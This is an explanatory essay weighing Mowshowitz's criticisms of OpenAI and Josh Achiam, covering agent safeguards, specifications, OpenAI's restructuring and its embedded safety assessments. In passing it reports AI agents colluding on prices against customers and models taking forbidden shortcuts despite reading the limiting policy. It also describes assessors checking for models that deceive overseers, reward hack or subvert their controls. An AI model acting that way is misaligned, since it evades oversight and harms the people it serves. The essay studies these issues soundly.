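Safeguards such as approval requests may not last. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to open dots to more subscribers as a move against a rival agent from Meta. If customers find approval requests annoying, the company that asks least often has an advantage. Mowshowitz worries about this kind of pressure.

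### Competition or collaboration?

Mowshowitz and Achiam also drew opposite conclusions from an early experiment of this sort. In 2023 the entrepreneur Joshua Browder gave AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through tasks by itself, access to his bank, credit report and email. He reported that he was $217.85 better off so far. Achiam commented that this was one reason he thought competition over resources was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He wrote that "there just isn't a competition" because the conditions were right for enthusiastic collaboration.

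Mowshowitz took Achiam to mean that the AIs would collaborate with each other, and asked why anyone should expect that. He added that if they all did, it might look a lot like AIs taking control together. Achiam more likely meant collaboration between people and AIs, because he was following up his argument that AI doesn't need to seize what people give it, and Browder had just given it a lot.

On that reading, Achiam has a good point about how the relationship begins, but he does not answer Mowshowitz's main worry. Browder's agent may work very well for Browder and still compete with other people's agents. If millions of people tell their agents to make them richer, the owners who give their agents the most freedom may win, and the others will have to do the same or lose out.

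*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested copies of a small DeepSeek model as rival sellers setting prices. Two sellers reached sustained collusion after about 195 rounds on average and four after about 542, while five never did within 1,000 rounds. This suggests that agents can cooperate but don't always, and that their cooperation can come at the expense of the people they deal with. A market with millions of agents is closer to the five-seller case, which favors Mowshowitz's expectation of competition but doesn't show that the competition would end in catastrophe. One commenter thought it could do enormous damage but would probably stop short of an existential catastrophe, because people would keep more control over their agents than Mowshowitz assumes.

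### Can anyone write the rules down?

At the end of 2022 Achiam complained that almost nobody in alignment was saying "we just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". A specification states in writing how an AI should behave, and developers can use it in training and testing. A year later he was pleased that this had changed, and mentioned a talk on the subject by the physicist Max Tegmark. Mowshowitz was glad that people were trying, but had no idea how their specifications could solve the problem.

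Khlaaf and her co-authors had already run into the difficulty of specifying what a program should do. A developer needs a specification to judge whether the program is correct. Ordinary language can express almost any intention but is imprecise, and the precise formal languages that engineers use for safety-critical systems are too demanding for everyday work. The problem is worse for a general agent, because its specification has to cover subjects like honesty and harm.

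AI companies have written their specifications in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, sets out, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, a software developer and a user give conflicting ones. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for good behavior and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Achiam was right that writing specifications would become a serious part of the work, but both documents are general guides to conduct and not much like the exhaustive rules for each field that he called for in April 2023.

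Getting a model to follow a specification is a separate problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 83% of the runs where a model had clearly taken a shortcut to finish the job, it had first opened the policy or another document setting out the limits. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved method was blocked. Either reminding them of the policy or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut this to 4. Most safety engineers would welcome a simple change that prevented two thirds of failures, but 4 in 18 is still far too many for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

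In August 2023, Achiam called *Her* the only film about AI that correctly predicts the future. In the 2013 film, a man falls in love with his AI assistant, and the AIs eventually leave humanity behind. Achiam saw it as a world where prosaic alignment, meaning extensions of current training methods, is imperfect but prevents disaster, and the AIs still want to go their own way.

Mowshowitz objected that the AIs in *Her* spare people because the story needs them to, and he feared that Achiam's optimism depended on real AIs being equally considerate. Achiam had agreed "1000%" with someone who said that the film succeeds because it is mainly about predicting humans, which makes it poor evidence about AIs. A commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether alignment can partly succeed. If it can, a future somewhat like the film's is plausible, but the film makes little sense if alignment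 must either work completely or fail completely.

### Which values should AI protect?

A specification also needs a purpose. In July 2023 Achiam accused many alignment researchers of not knowing what they were "actually trying to protect". He wrote that they wanted AI to share human values but took little interest in the range of values people hold, and that many of them lived in unusual ways that rejected much of that range. He called it a cop-out to say that researchers should first stop AI from killing everyone and deal with cultural values later.

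He asked whether they wanted to preserve the human body, present political beliefs, or people's freedom to change such things. If they meant freedom, he asked what counts as free enough, since people's opinions depend so heavily on what happens to influence them.

Mowshowitz replied that his side had taken the question seriously for years. Yudkowsky had written at length about value since the late 2000s, and argued that it is fragile, so an AI with almost the right values could still produce a nearly worthless future. In one of his examples, an AI that understood everything people enjoy, but not that they get bored and want variety, might have them repeat a single perfect experience forever. On this view, a confident list of human values is dangerous because a small omission could become permanent.

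Yudkowsky's proposed solution was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and had grown closer together, and would then act on the wishes that converged. Mowshowitz was not confident that CEV would deliver much of what he values, though he would accept it. For now, he wanted to keep humans alive and in control so they could choose later. He also argued that developers can learn how to give an AI a chosen set of values before anyone decides which ones, and that AI could then help people decide.

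This answers part of the charge. Mowshowitz can say that he is protecting people's ability to decide, and he has a reason for not being more specific. Because dead people cannot decide anything, he can also rule out the worst outcomes without a complete theory of value.

But Achiam had anticipated the proposal to let people choose later when he asked what would make such a choice free enough, and Mowshowitz does not answer that. CEV has the same gap, because somebody must decide whose wishes to include and what kind of further thinking would improve them. The question is also more urgent than a plan to choose later suggests, because Mowshowitz himself expects people to want an AI's advice on every decision, so AI may shape their values long before they make that choice. Developers can prohibit lies and threats without settling these philosophical questions, but they still have to decide how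 far an assistant may go in changing its user's mind.

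## What did the statements show about OpenAI's plans?

Achiam's old tweets showed very little about OpenAI's plans. Mowshowitz's long post is almost entirely about Achiam's beliefs. Mowshowitz made his claims about the company's direction a week earlier, in *AI #84*, where he argued that if the person in Achiam's job did not believe in existential risk from misalignment, OpenAI was in effect saying that it would proceed without "any attempt to avoid AI killing everyone".

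For that conclusion to follow, four things had to be true:

1. Achiam thought misaligned AI posed no existential risk.
2. He still thought so in October 2024.
3. His job was to prevent that kind of catastrophe, so his views would decide how hard OpenAI tried.
4. Nobody else at OpenAI was trying.

Mowshowitz admitted he had been wrong about the first claim. He had little evidence for the second, because all the tweets in his post predated the appointment. The third rested on confusing mission alignment with alignment research, which Mia Glaese ran. Her job also counts against the fourth, since a company with a head of alignment research is making some attempt at alignment, even if a poor one.

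Even if Achiam had denied the risk, his appointment would have been weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions, because Altman had other reasons to pick him, such as his long service and background in safety research. To use invented numbers, a company that had given up on preventing catastrophe might choose someone with his views 60% of the time, and a company that had not might do so 40% of the time. A reader who started at even odds would then put the chance that OpenAI had given up at only 60%.

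OpenAI also did some of what Achiam had asked for when it published its Model Spec, four months before his appointment gave him any authority there. His tweets may be a better guide to common opinions inside OpenAI than to what he would change.

### The case that did not depend on Achiam

When he apologized, Mowshowitz stood by the rest of his section on OpenAI, most of which was not about Achiam. He also did not withdraw his comments elsewhere in the issue about Altman's appearance at a developer conference.

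In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in 2024. At the conference that October, Altman said it was very important to worry about the "sci-fi ways" AI could go wrong, and that OpenAI had people thinking about them. Mowshowitz thought this was a sad replacement for a fifth of the company's computing power. He misremembered the pledge, which covered only the computing power secured by July 2023 and so should have become easier to keep as OpenAI bought more chips.

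Altman also called iterative deployment, the practice of releasing more capable models one step at a time and fixing problems as they appear, "our best safety system". It helps because millions of users find faults that no safety team would have thought to look for. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was relying on people still being in charge after something went wrong. He added that a model could be unsafe before release, while the company is training it or testing it internally, and that someone could steal it before the safety work is finished.

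The evidence about rushed testing came from Deepa Seetharaman, a Wall Street Journal reporter whom *AI #84* quotes at length. She reported that executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference, so safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. The first results, from incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough. People familiar with the project said that a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do dangerous or illegal things.

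Mowshowitz did not think GPT-4o was dangerous and saw no reason to have held it back, but he worried that a company that rushed its checks to beat a rival's announcement would do the same when the stakes were higher. His worry is fair, and the rushed checks are better evidence of OpenAI's likely behavior than Achiam's tweets, because they show how managers acted under pressure. Mowshowitz saw the rush as part of a pattern, since Murati had repeatedly delayed products she thought were not ready. But those delays also show that a senior executive could hold back a launch, at least until she left.

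Mowshowitz also noticed a footnote in a book by the forecaster Nate Silver, reporting that Altman had called self-improving AI "really scary" and said OpenAI was not pursuing it. Mowshowitz thought this contradicted the company's own policies, because OpenAI intended to use its o1 model for AI research and the superalignment team had been trying to build an automated alignment researcher. Altman may have meant something narrower, such as an AI that rewrites itself with no people involved. Even so, a chief executive's statements about self-improvement are far better evidence of a company's plans than what one of his employees once said to effective altruists.

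The most definite plan in the issue was to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors' profits were capped. In October 2024 the company was raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the new investors could ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years. Mowshowitz called the conversion a "clear theft of resources" from the nonprofit and expected OpenAI to get away with it.

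OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. Mowshowitz was right that the conversion would go through. Whether it was theft depends on the price, since a charity may give up assets for fair value, as he acknowledged. The stake is worth an enormous amount, but under the old rules the nonprofit would have received everything above the profit cap, which could have been worth far more if AGI made as much money as OpenAI hoped. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said she had joined partly because of the cap and the nonprofit's control, and that removing them now was at least as bad as never having had them.

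### The end of the mission alignment team

OpenAI broke up Achiam's team about sixteen months after creating his role. Platformer broke the news in February 2026 and reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. A spokesperson said they were doing similar work in their new roles, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist after disbanding its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described the change as routine for a fast-moving company but did not disclose who had gone where, so outsiders could not check the spokesperson's claim.

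Achiam became chief futurist. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that he described the job in terms of the mission his old team had promoted. He would work with Jason Pruet, an OpenAI physicist, but Data Phoenix could not establish whether he would have his own team.

吕 calls the new job nominal and writes that Achiam no longer had the power to review new products before launch. That would be a serious loss, but 吕 gives no source for it. Altman did not mention this power when he announced the original role, so Achiam may never have had it.

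The change still reasonably counts against OpenAI, because a named team with a leader can object to a decision as a group, while seven people scattered across a company have to object individually. But the 2024 appointment also looks less important than Mowshowitz first thought, because OpenAI was able to end the arrangement within a year and a half, whatever Achiam believed about extinction.

In May 2026 Achiam testified in Musk v. Altman, the case in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. He described challenging Musk over safety in 2018, when Achiam had only recently become a full-time employee and Musk was one of the company's most powerful founders. The story suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against Musk. It also suggests that Achiam was willing to raise safety concerns with a boss, which a search through his old tweets would miss.

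### Why he left

In early July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. According to 吕, Achiam gave no specific reason and said he had been thinking about it for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could become, so it seemed possible to pursue the same mission outside a leading lab. He still believed people could reach a peaceful future of unprecedented prosperity. Mowshowitz gave the farewell message its own entry in *AI #179 Part 2* and summed it up as "Never stop."

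吕 presents Achiam's departure as the latest in a wave of exits by people who cared about safety, and names Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Murati. All three had left by the end of 2024, so their exits are poor evidence of a wave in 2026. Axios treated Achiam's exit as part of a wider change of senior staff before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. His explanation contains no complaint about the company, though people who resign often don't make their complaints public.

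In 2024, the reader predicted that Achiam would either quit within about a year or stay on for public relations, but soon withdrew the prediction. The first part was wrong, because Achiam stayed for 22 months. Nothing in his stated reasons for leaving suggests that he had become more afraid of misalignment. The assessment of AI and international security that he co-wrote was more than public relations, though "chief futurist" might sound like a public relations job to a sceptic.

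### Letting outsiders in

A few months after Achiam left, OpenAI changed its safety plans in a way that bears directly on Mowshowitz's 2024 criticisms. It had already worked with outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice to GPT-4, when outside groups began to evaluate early versions of models before release. For GPT-5, these groups studied, among other things, whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Mowshowitz therefore exaggerated when he wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had nothing apart from iterative deployment.

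Testing a finished model from outside has limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that the risks also depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally. Assessors who work inside the company can look at its systems, documents and staff.

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four participating organizations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce,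 explained their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
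| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Altman said that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of his promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like ordinary contract work.

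OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its report, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know there is a gap, but an employee's warning could still stay out of the report for lack of other proof.

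GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo's two reports in four months would be frequent enough, but visits of six weeks and four months are not continuous. A company could behave well for a few months and then become careless under pressure, as Seetharaman's sources said OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

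OpenAI said the pilot program fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from that stronger promise, but hoped the pilot would lead OpenAI to fulfill it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released data on how well its models had learned to predict text over the years, which he called an excellent sign.

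The pilot also partly answers his 2024 objection to iterative deployment, which was that a model could become dangerous before anyone released it. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and one of the claims Apollo will check is that no model has tried to subvert its controls while working inside OpenAI.
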